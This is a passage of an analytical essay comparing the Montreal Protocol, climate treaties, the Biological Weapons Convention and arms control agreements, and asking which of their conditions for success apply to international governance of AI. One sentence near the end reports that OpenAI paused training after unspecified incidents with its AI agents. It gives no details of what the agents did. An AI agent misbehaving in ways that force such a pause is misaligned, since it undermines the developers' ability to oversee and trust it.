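National self-interest explains much of the cut. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2007) compared each treaty's costs and benefits for the United States. For ozone, he drew on a 1988 Environmental Protection Agency estimate that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion. The benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths over more than a century, came to about $3.6 trillion if other countries took part and about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone. For Kyoto, he used a model by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, in which the American cost was $325 billion and the benefit was $12 billion.

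Benefits that far in the future are very uncertain, but acting alone would still have been worthwhile unless the estimate was at least about 65 times too high. The United States therefore had good reason to cut CFCs even without a treaty. Still, more than half of its expected benefit came from other countries' participation.

The Kyoto figures partly reflect that treaty's design, since a protocol that left out China and India could slow warming only slightly. Daniel Magraw, then head of the Center for International Environmental Law, objected that the comparison played down the differences between the two problems. Far more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and limiting it takes a much wider range of measures (Magraw (2008)). His objection supports Sunstein's explanation more than it undermines it, because the number of activities involved is a large part of why cutting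 greenhouse gases costs more.

Countries' support for treaties varied with the issue. Orszag and Dinan (2008) point out in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the United States was an early supporter of ozone controls but mostly opposed binding limits on greenhouse gases, while Britain was reluctant about ozone controls and supported the greenhouse gas limits.

The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that even the early cuts in CFC emissions were largely voluntary. Many countries reduced their emissions in the late 1980s, before the protocol required it. The pattern fitted a model in which each country cuts only as far as its own benefit justifies, with richer countries cutting more. On this view, the early cuts are another case of the selection effect.

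The argument is stronger for those years than for later ones. Some of the early cuts may have been preparation for limits that governments and companies could see coming, as Simmons and Hopkins argued about the IMF. A country willing to make a first cut on its own might not have ended all use by 1996. Murdoch and Sandler's evidence also has little bearing on China and India, where CFC use was still growing and which joined only after being offered money.

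Scott Barrett, the economist who criticised Kyoto's design, gives most of the credit to the trade restrictions. Without them, a country outside the treaty could have attracted CFC producers and sold to everyone else. To use invented numbers, say that switching to substitutes costs a country 10, and losing all its foreign markets for the goods concerned would cost it 40. If treaty members make up a tenth of those markets, staying out costs the country only 4, so it stays out. If they make up half, staying out costs 20, so it joins, and each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest. The protocol could take effect only once countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so from the start it had enough members to make staying out more costly than joining.

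The threat was also believable, because carrying it out protected members' own industries. Taiwan offers some evidence that the threat worked. Taiwan could not join a UN treaty, but its manufacturers depended heavily on exports, and it followed the protocol's schedule. For most other countries, it is hard to separate the effect of the threat from the effects of the fund, the grace period and concern about ozone.

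Companies moved quickly to find substitutes once they expected limits on CFCs. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had cut back its research on alternatives in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it said that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them, and it supported international limits. A treaty suited DuPont better than American rules alone because it would also bind its European competitors. Cheap substitutes were therefore partly a result of regulation, though they also had to be chemically possible. No rule could have produced them that quickly if refrigeration had depended on CFCs as heavily as the world economy depended on fossil fuels.

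The ozone treaty probably had little effect on whether the United States would act, but a large effect on how far and how fast other countries did. The ozone regime is stronger evidence for trade penalties and payments than anything in the climate regime, but governments needed them mainly to bring in reluctant countries, since the largest consumer of ozone-depleting chemicals already wanted the outcome.

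### CFC-11 and the gaps in reporting

The protocol relies on governments to report their own production and use. By 2010 they were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, and the decline in its concentration in the air should have been steadily speeding up. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American atmospheric agency, and his colleagues reported that the decline had instead slowed by about half after 2012. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, roughly a quarter, which suggested that someone was making the gas in secret.

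Other researchers traced much of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, using measurements from a South Korean island and a Japanese one. The instruments recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from eastern China, and a model of the winds pointed mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. In 2019 the researchers estimated that eastern China's emissions had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The Environmental Investigation Agency had meanwhile found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

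China inspected factories and closed illegal plants. World emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and emissions from eastern China returned to their earlier level. Exposure was enough to make China act, without punishment under the treaty, because the violators were companies breaking Chinese law and the government had no stake in protecting them. But the increase went undetected for more than five years, and nobody has located the source of the rest of it because much of the world is out of range of the monitoring stations.

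Scientists could detect this violation without entering any factories because CFC-11 spreads throughout the atmosphere and has no natural source. They are now finding other discrepancies the same way. According to KT Press, reported emissions of HFC-23, a waste gas from chemical plants, do not match estimates from atmospheric measurements. IISD reports that gaps between monitoring and reporting were one of the more contentious subjects at the members' meeting in November 2025.

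The most serious remaining gap in the protocol is its exemption for ozone-depleting substances that factories use up in making other chemicals. Negotiators allowed it because they assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that such use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 percent now escapes, according to Down To Earth's account of the study. At current rates, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

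### A total ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", or weapons designed to deliver them. The rule therefore depends on intention, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb.

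The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block an investigation. Since 1987 members have also agreed to exchange information about their laboratories every year, but many don't send any.

Western governments accepted such a loose arrangement partly because they were giving up little. President Richard Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, more than two years before the signing, after advisers told him that the weapons had limited military value for a country with nuclear ones. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the ban was shallow for the United States but would have been deep for the Soviet Union if Soviet leaders had intended to comply.

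The Soviet government expanded its programme instead. In the early 1970s it set up a network of research institutes and factories called Biopreparat, which was officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that a plant he had run in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in about seven months of wartime production.

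In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials voiced suspicions in 1980 but could not prove them, and the meat story persuaded some Western scientists. Western governments learned the size of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Alibek defected in 1992, the year Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. In 1994 a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson showed that the Sverdlovsk victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

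### Would inspections have worked?

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) drew lessons for AI from five security agreements and concluded that the lack of verification had undermined the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet case seems to support this conclusion. The large Soviet programme ran for almost two decades, and outsiders learned about it from defectors instead of the treaty's procedures.

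The other explanation is that inspectors would have failed too, because of the biology. The same fermenters and freeze-dryers can be used to make vaccine or anthrax. A nuclear inspector can measure uranium and check whether any is missing, but bacteria multiply, so a government can destroy its stock before a visit and grow a new one from a small sample. There is no biological equivalent of the 25 kilograms of uranium that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

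In January 1991 an American and British team visited four Biopreparat sites. Thanks to Pasechnik, the team knew where to go and what to look for. The inspectors saw far more equipment than the stated research needed, and chambers for testing how germs spread through the air. One chamber had dents that looked as if explosives had made them, but their hosts blamed careless builders. The inspectors left convinced that the Soviet Union was making weapons. Soviet officials, however, had a civilian explanation for everything the team had seen, and they went on denying the programme. Later visits to civilian sites ended in the mid-1990s, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

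Iraq was easier to expose. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors repeatedly visited a site called Al Hakam, which Iraq said produced animal feed. Their breakthrough came from suppliers' records, which showed that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted having made biological weapons agents, and it revealed much more after a senior official defected the next month. The inspectors needed four years even with the powers that Iraq had accepted after losing the war.

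The ban on chemical weapons is evidence that inspectors can police technology with peaceful uses. Chemical plants can make pesticides or nerve agents, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, that visits industrial sites and has overseen the destruction of declared stockpiles. A military arsenal of chemical weapons requires tonnes of agent and particular ingredients, which inspectors can track. Even so, Syria used chemical weapons after joining the convention.

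Inspections would probably have made the Soviet programme slower, more expensive and harder to hide, especially at large production plants. They would have been much less likely to prove what the programme was for. The Soviet Union was also very unlikely to accept them in 1972, because it had long refused to allow foreign inspectors on its territory. It might well not have signed a convention that required strict inspections.

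### The American rejection in 2001

Members tried to fix the problem after the Cold War. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, allowed short visits to some of them, and let investigators look into suspected violations. By the spring of 2001 the chairman had produced a complete draft.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the protocol. He said it would not make violators easier to catch and would put national security and companies' confidential information at risk. The United States then pushed to end the negotiations, and they have never resumed in that form.

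Both objections had some basis. The United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry, and the visits were too short and too tightly controlled by the hosts to reveal a well-hidden programme. But the US government also had its own secrets. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and planned to make a more potent strain of anthrax, to learn how to defend against such weapons. The government said this was legal, and it may have been. An inspector who found another country doing the same work would have had trouble telling whether it was defensive.

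The protocol's supporters replied that even weak visits would have deterred some cheating and given members a regular way to ask questions. No one can test this because no comparable system of visits has applied to biology in peacetime.

Members still have no agreed way to settle accusations. The State Department said in its 2024 report on compliance that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programmes, and Russia denies it. In 2022 Russia became the first member to take a formal complaint to the Security Council, accusing the United States and Ukraine of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Russia and China voted for an investigation, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the Council's other ten members abstained.

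## Whether design or problem explains the results

The Soviet Union broke a biological weapons ban that had no inspectors, while governments largely kept an ozone treaty backed by trade restrictions. Inspectors and penalties may explain the difference, but so may the problems themselves, since germs are much easier to hide than missiles and CFCs turned out to be cheap to replace.

### The cases side by side

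The table covers the seven agreements, or groups of agreements, that called for states to give something up, so it leaves out the IPCC. The third column is the least certain because it is a judgement about what would have happened without each agreement.

| Case | Outcome | Likely share owed to the agreement | Verification | Penalties | Cost of restraint | States needed | Substitute available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
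| US–Russian warhead treaties | World total down from about 70,000 to 12,000 | Small for the size of the cuts, larger for their predictability | Satellites, then inspections | None written; the other side could rebuild | High until about 1989, then low | Two | The weapons they kept |
| Nuclear test bans | Ten known tests since September 1996 | Moderate, mainly for China and France | Worldwide sensors | None written; rivals could test too | Low for the United States, higher for China | Five recognised powers, plus a few outsiders | Simulation |
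| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nine nuclear-armed states | Real but of unknown size | Inspections | Left to other governments | Low for most members, high for a few | Every state tempted to build a bomb | A nuclear-armed ally |
| Kyoto Protocol | Members complied; world emissions rose | Nothing to several percent of members' emissions | National reports and expert review | Weak, and avoidable by leaving | High | All large emitters | Few cheap ones |
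| Paris Agreement | Emissions still rising, but more slowly | Some effect on pledges, less on emissions | National reports and expert review | None | High but falling | All large emitters | Increasingly |
| Montreal Protocol | Nearly 99 percent phased out | Small for the American decision to act, large for speed and spread | National reports and air measurements | Trade restrictions | Low | Main producers and users | Yes, within years |
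| Biological Weapons Convention | Soviet programme grew | Almost none in the Soviet case | None | None | Low for the United States, high for the Soviet Union | Any state with suitable laboratories | Nuclear weapons, for those that had them |

How much states had to lose from restraint fits the outcomes better than any other feature. States restrained themselves most when they no longer had much to lose by giving something up, as with CFCs, nuclear tests and surplus warheads. The strength of penalties fits the outcomes less well, because only the Montreal Protocol had strong ones and nuclear testing stopped almost completely without them.

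Seven cases are far too few to tell five explanations apart, though, and some of the table's entries depend on hindsight. A table made in 1985 would probably have listed no cheap substitute for CFCs, because DuPont had cut back its research on alternatives.

### Comparing the cases in pairs

The Montreal and Kyoto protocols both set binding limits and made industrialised countries act first, yet CFC use almost ended under Montreal while greenhouse gas emissions kept rising under Kyoto. This suggests that the results differed because of the problems rather than the design of the treaties. A small number of companies made CFCs and could switch to other chemicals, whereas most of the world economy ran on fossil fuels.

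Only the Montreal Protocol had trade restrictions, a large fund and eventual deadlines for developing countries, and these features could also explain why China and India accepted limits on CFCs but not on carbon dioxide. However, Montreal's negotiators could use such tools partly because of what they were regulating. Customs officers can stop a shipment of CFCs or refrigerators, but almost every traded product takes fossil fuel to make, so an equivalent rule for carbon would have affected nearly all trade.

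HFCs, which replaced CFCs in many uses, help a little to separate the effect of design from that of the problem, because both protocols cover them. China and India had no limits under Kyoto but accepted a schedule for reducing HFCs under Montreal's Kigali Amendment. Governments that refused limits on greenhouse gases in general were therefore willing to limit one group of gases that relatively few factories make and other chemicals can replace. Montreal's fund probably also helped persuade them, so design is still part of the explanation. It is too early to judge the results, since most developing countries' limits began only in 2024 or will begin in 2028.

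Kyoto tried to cut emissions with binding targets, and Paris with pledges that governments wrote themselves. Neither had much visible effect on world emissions, which again suggests that the problem matters more than the design. But the problem had changed by the time of Paris, because solar power was much cheaper and China's emissions had grown enormously. Harder conditions could have offset a better design, or cheaper technology could have made up for a worse one. Neither treaty had a penalty that a government needed to fear, so comparing them also cannot show what a strong penalty would have done.

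START and the Biological Weapons Convention bound the same two rivals. Both countries complied with START, which had inspectors, but the Soviet Union broke the biological ban, which had none. On its face, this is good evidence that inspections improve compliance. A change of leadership does not explain the difference, because from 1988 Gorbachev's government let American inspectors into missile bases under the INF Treaty while still hiding its biological weapons factories.

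This pair is a poor comparison because outsiders could see what one treaty limited much more easily than what the other did. The first SALT agreement is a useful comparison with the biological ban, since governments signed both within weeks of each other in 1972 and neither had inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union broadly kept to SALT. Satellites could count silos but could not tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant, so observability may matter more than inspectors. This comparison is also imperfect, because SALT required much less than the biological ban. The United States also had less to threaten in response to a biological violation than to a missile violation, because it had already ended its own biological programme.

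### Studies of many regimes

In a 2002 study, Edward Miles, Arild Underdal and colleagues compared 14 regimes, most of them environmental but including nuclear non-proliferation. They split the regimes into parts, or into periods before and after major changes, which gave them 44 cases, 37 of them usable. They wrote case studies and converted their judgements into scores for how malign each problem was, meaning how much interests conflicted, and how well people understood it. They also scored each regime's "problem-solving capacity", which covered its institutions, its informal leadership and the power of the states pushing for action.

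Breitmeier and colleagues later reanalysed these data. They reported that when a regime with high capacity faced a well-understood problem that was not malign, the odds of a significant improvement in behaviour were 19 to 1, or 95 percent. When a regime with low capacity faced a malign and poorly understood problem, the odds were 1 to 8, or 11 percent. We cannot tell from these figures how much capacity contributed, because the problems also differed in how malign and how well understood they were. The 19 to 1 figure is probably an estimate from a statistical model, since observing such odds directly would take at least 20 cases and the reanalysis had only 12 cases of problems that were not malign.

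Malign problems were less of an obstacle than Miles and his colleagues had expected, unless they were also poorly understood. In the reanalysis, which controlled for one other factor at a time, the average correlation between malignity and improved behaviour was only −0.11, on a scale from −1 to 1. It was −0.36 for uncertainty about the problem and 0.40 for a balance of power that favoured the states pushing for action. Malignity had a stronger effect in a second database of 23 regimes, where its average correlation was −0.27 with compliance and −0.31 with the regime's contribution to solving the problem.

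In the second database, regimes with demanding and detailed rules did better on both measures. Legally binding rules made almost no difference to compliance, and regimes that had them contributed less to solving the problem. Breitmeier and colleagues suggest that governments may resist binding commitments as the rules become more demanding, which fits the move from Kyoto to Paris. The data did not settle whether enforcement works better than the help and openness that Chayes and Chayes recommended.

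Several problems limit what these numbers can show. The experts who rated a problem's difficulty usually knew how the regime had turned out, and a solved problem can look easy afterwards. Parts of the same regime also share members and history, so the 37 cases contain less information than 37 separate regimes would. The statistical models predicted many of the improvements within regimes over time but missed every decline, which makes them much less useful for judging whether arrangements such as New START or inspections in Iran will last.

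### The synthesis of 224 studies

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues combined existing research instead of coding regimes themselves. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that they searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects. They pooled 82 of these, covering 53 treaties. The paper describes the 82 as the higher-quality studies, while co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work* that they were the ones that reported results in enough detail.

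Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, the sea and security showed no significant effect on average. The researchers compared four design features in these fields: enforcement, complaint procedures, oversight and transparency. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that future treaties in these fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement mechanisms.

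The evidence does not fully support that advice. To compare effects on outcomes as different as child labour and trade, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. Suppose one treaty cuts pollution by 7 percent with a standard error of 7, and another raises trade by 2 percent with a standard error of 0.5. The first scores 1 and the second scores 4, although the second effect is smaller. Trade researchers have data on thousands of pairs of countries over many years, so part of trade's advantage could come from more precise estimates.

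Some treaties can also work even when the average effect does not differ significantly from zero. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties outside trade may lack enough rigorous research. Coverage of security is especially uneven because the synthesis included only treaties with more than two countries, which excludes SALT, the INF Treaty, START and New START.

The selection effect remains a problem, because pooling many studies does not remove a bias that they share. It may explain another finding, that effects looked larger at signature than at ratification or entry into force. The researchers attribute this to socialisation, meaning that negotiations create contact and shared expectations that change how governments behave. But governments may also sign just after changing course for other reasons, as von Stein found with the IMF article.

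The researchers' published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already listed a comparison by enforcement, which makes the result on enforcement more credible than one found by searching the data until something turned up. But at that stage they counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement alongside fines. The finding is a reason to take penalties seriously, but it does not show that adding a penalty to Kyoto or the Biological Weapons Convention would have worked.

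### When the problem shapes the design

One objection to all these comparisons is that governments choose a treaty's design to suit the problem. *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Mitchell, 2006) compares the Montreal Protocol with the convention on trade in endangered species. A limited number of factories made ozone-depleting chemicals, but millions of people could smuggle animals or plants. That difference made the ozone treaty easier to enforce and also influenced which enforcement rules governments wrote. Similarly, Mitchell argues that governments may ban harmful activities that have affordable alternatives but only slow the growth of others.

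If the problem completely determined the design, nobody could learn anything about design by comparing treaties, because any two treaties with different rules would also deal with different problems. Mitchell makes a related criticism of the 2002 study. Miles and his colleagues deliberately chose regimes with a wide range of problems, which made their sample more representative but made it harder to tell what caused the results.

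Strict rules would look better than they are if governments accepted them only on easy problems, as people who make this objection often assume, but worse if governments added penalties where the temptation to cheat was greatest. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs (1998) found a correlation of 0.74 between depth of cooperation and the extent of enforcement in a set of environmental agreements, so governments that demanded larger changes from one another had usually also agreed on stronger enforcement. This supports the argument about shallow treaties he made with Rocke and Barsoom, although it doesn't show that the enforcement produced the changes. It also means that a simple comparison could understate what enforcement achieves.

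Downs explains why penalties are hard to use for some problems, even when governments badly want them. A country that breaks a pollution treaty still benefits from everyone else's cuts, and each member has less reason to punish it as membership grows. Members may then have to link the treaty to something they can withhold, as members of the Montreal Protocol did with trade.

Negotiators do have some freedom in how they design agreements, however. Mitchell proposes comparing agreements that address very similar problems, such as the eight multilateral agreements on tuna fishing in the high seas. States have variously used catch quotas, minimum fish sizes, closed seasons and limits on fishing effort, and some of the rules are binding while others are not. He does not report which rules worked best. Governments can also change a treaty's design over time. They added the ozone treaty's fund only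 after China and India had stayed out.

Studies of existing treaties also leave out problems on which governments never reached agreement. Dimitrov gave global deforestation as an example. If the hardest problems tend to produce no treaty, studying only treaties makes cooperation look easier than it is. This bias matters most to people who want an agreement where none exists.

The nature of the problem seems to determine whether the most important states will accept serious limits. Once those states are willing, a treaty's design can affect how many others join, how fast they act and whether they trust one another to continue. The ozone treaty is the best evidence for this. The Non-Proliferation Treaty provides some evidence too, since suppliers and allies had to want restraint before the treaty could help them demand it. The climate treaties are consistent with this view but do not test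 it, because no government has tried strong penalties on carbon dioxide worldwide.

### Conditions the cases support

The cases and the larger studies support five conditions for success, with different degrees of confidence:

- Restraint is cheap for the states that matter most, or a substitute makes it cheap. The evidence is strong. It holds for CFCs, American nuclear testing and surplus warheads, and slow progress on fossil fuels fits it too. The main weakness is that people often judge the cost after seeing what governments did.
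- Outsiders can observe whether states are keeping their promises. The evidence is moderate. Missiles, large nuclear tests and CFC-11 support it, and the Soviet germ programme shows what can happen otherwise. Detection alone did not stop North Korea.
- Members can offer payments or make threats that reach reluctant states, and it is in their own interest to carry them out. The evidence is moderate. It comes mainly from the ozone treaty and from pressure to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty after India's 1974 test, with weaker support from Hoffman and colleagues.
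- Governments understand the problem well enough to agree on what would reduce it. The evidence is moderate for environmental treaties, where both databases support it, and thin for weapons. Climate change shows that understanding is not enough.
- Only a few states have to agree. The evidence is weak. Two governments could negotiate START, and Poirier and Hoffman report signs that treaties from larger negotiating forums have less effect. But the ozone treaty eventually included everyone, and it needed only the main producers and consumers to get started.

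## Which of these conditions AI shares

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons or climate change argue more often from how an institution works than from what it achieved. An inspection agency's design can seem well suited to AI even if inspections contributed little to the restraint people credit to the agency.

### How writers use the records

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some study the first years after the discovery of fission, and others study strategy between rival powers, international institutions, or safety rules within one country. Hatz's main finding is that authors use the comparison for more than finding an existing regime to copy. They also borrow ideas such as deterrence, look for mistakes to avoid, and revive bold old proposals to make new ones easier to discuss.

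In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They warn that rivals will also see an AI plan that locks in one country's lead as unfair.

The debate about an "IAEA for AI" is mostly about the agency's form rather than its results. Supporters list what the agency does, such as setting standards and inspecting sites, and critics reply that software is harder to track than uranium. Some critics do argue from results, pointing to the agency's trouble with enforcement. Hatz does not try to estimate how much difference any nuclear institution made, though she repeats the philosopher Toby Ord's warning that history does not directly show what would have happened otherwise.

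Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, bases his argument on how well inspectors and sensors performed under non-proliferation treaties, American–Russian arms limits and test bans. The strongest verification system for each kind of treaty had no known major failures, although weaker predecessors had missed secret nuclear facilities. He infers that, with preparation, governments could verify rules on training large AI models. Engineers would need to find affordable ways to check AI chips without exposing their owners' data, and governments would need to start with a limited inspection system that they could expand. The United States and the Soviet Union did this when they inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

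The detection record Baker describes covers only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and it would not include a violation that nobody discovered. A good detection record also doesn't mean that governments will keep letting inspectors in. Russia had already refused to resume New START inspections when Baker's report came out, and Iran has since shut out most of the IAEA's inspectors.

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, reached the opposite conclusion for Chatham House, a British think tank. They call the IAEA's inspections "extraordinarily successful" except in Iraq, which is generous, since the agency also missed a Syrian reactor. They still reject it as a model, because nuclear weapons need special materials that leave measurable traces, while AI is mostly software. They recommend a body inspired by the IPCC because they see the IPCC as a broad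 and inclusive source of evidence, but they don't mention anything it has achieved.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), published by RAND, an American research organisation, compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Of the four, only nuclear technology combines serious security risks, civilian and military uses, high costs of entry, and physical assets that governments can control. Encryption also posed serious security risks but had no physical assets to control, and American export controls slowed its spread without stopping determined users. Vermeer concludes that parts of nuclear governance could suit AI if it proves dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor.

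That argument rests mainly on the structure of the problem. Vermeer also lists results, including that only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, but he compares that number with Kennedy's warning of up to 25, which is a weak baseline.

### The scientific panels

Two bodies already do something like the IPCC's work for AI, and one of them produces the International AI Safety Report. The British government commissioned the report after a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. Advisers nominated by governments comment on drafts, but the authors decide what to publish, so the report takes much less time to produce than an IPCC assessment. Governments also have less reason to feel bound by the findings, because their delegates have not approved each line.

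The other body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms independently of governments and companies, according to NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. They released a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva, and will publish their first comprehensive assessment in 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*.

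The case for both bodies rests mostly on their resemblance to the IPCC. The IPCC's record gives reason to hope that a panel can settle some facts and sometimes give governments a date or number to adopt. A panel on AI also has less time than the IPCC. The UN panel's members warned that clear evidence may come too late for governments to use, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

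WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports that more than 40 AI governance frameworks exist and that people rarely test whether they work. Anyone designing international rules for AI therefore has little evidence from AI itself and must rely on comparisons with other problems.

### Whether the main powers want restraint

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to slow its development. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments would hold their first meeting by November. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their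 differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

In Shenzhen on 19 November, shortly before meeting Xi Jinping, Donald Trump said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. But he added that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Xi had said in the summer that AI should be "always under human control" and had called for more laws, monitoring and emergency systems. At the summit, Xi asked for deeper cooperation without giving details.

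After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account was less specific. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Keeping such a promise requires little of either country unless one of them was planning to hand major military decisions to machines.

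Companies have gone further than governments. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks in August and delayed until 28 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused riskier kinds of this training for several weeks. In September the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) that OpenAI had paused training again after incidents with its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The company said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

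These pauses show that developers can stop quickly and will accept some loss when their own systems misbehave. They are weak evidence that the companies would accept a lasting limit, because each company acted alone, on its own terms, and could restart whenever it chose, as a state can under a nuclear testing moratorium.

Vermeer describes a scientific pause that worked. In the 1970s, geneticists worldwide halted certain experiments on combining DNA from different organisms until a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules. Few researchers were involved, the risks were technical, and everyone expected the pause to end. By contrast, AI developers ignored a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training, as did many of its signers.

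Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on 29 September (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It is shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, because companies can comply without slowing their AI development.

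### What restraint would cost

A government that limits its own AI developers risks losing economic growth and military advantage to a rival that does not. Trump has repeatedly given this as his reason for opposing international rules. A halt would also delay benefits that are much easier to see than those of another nuclear test, since more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to NDTV.

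Inspections alone could sustain a halt only if each government preferred a joint halt to racing ahead alone. As an invented example, suppose a government values a joint halt at 3, a race between both countries at 1, and halting while the other races at 0. If the other country halts with probability *p*, the expected value of halting is 3*p*.

If the government fears its own unchecked systems, racing ahead alone might be worth only 2. Racing is then worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), and the government does better by halting whenever *p* is above one half. Inspections could raise *p* above that level. If the government cares more about the lead, racing ahead alone might be worth 4. Racing is then worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), which is always 1 more than halting, so inspections cannot make halting the better choice without a penalty or a payment.

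Trump's statements fit the second set of numbers better. This could change if governments came to see the largest AI systems as a danger to whoever builds them. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of the bomb. They think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers reach a similar understanding.

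### How many would have to agree

AI meets this condition better than it meets the others. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. The UN panel also estimated that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and that China has 15 percent. The two governments could therefore limit most development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

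The 90 percent figure is less certain than it looks. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) reports the same shares, but its dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. Operators in China may also have good reason not to disclose what they own.

Chips in one country can also serve companies in another. On 16 November the United States tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies based in the United States are exempt, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A halt agreed only by the United States and China would need cooperation from countries like these or tight control over the chip supply.

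More countries will probably matter as training becomes more efficient. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Developers can also publish finished models, which anyone with enough chips can then run and no government can recall.

### What outsiders can observe

Afina and Lewis think inspections like the IAEA's would not work for AI, while Baker thinks the difficulties may be manageable. They are partly discussing different tasks. Afina and Lewis have in mind software that people use everywhere, and Baker considers only training that needs thousands of specialised chips.

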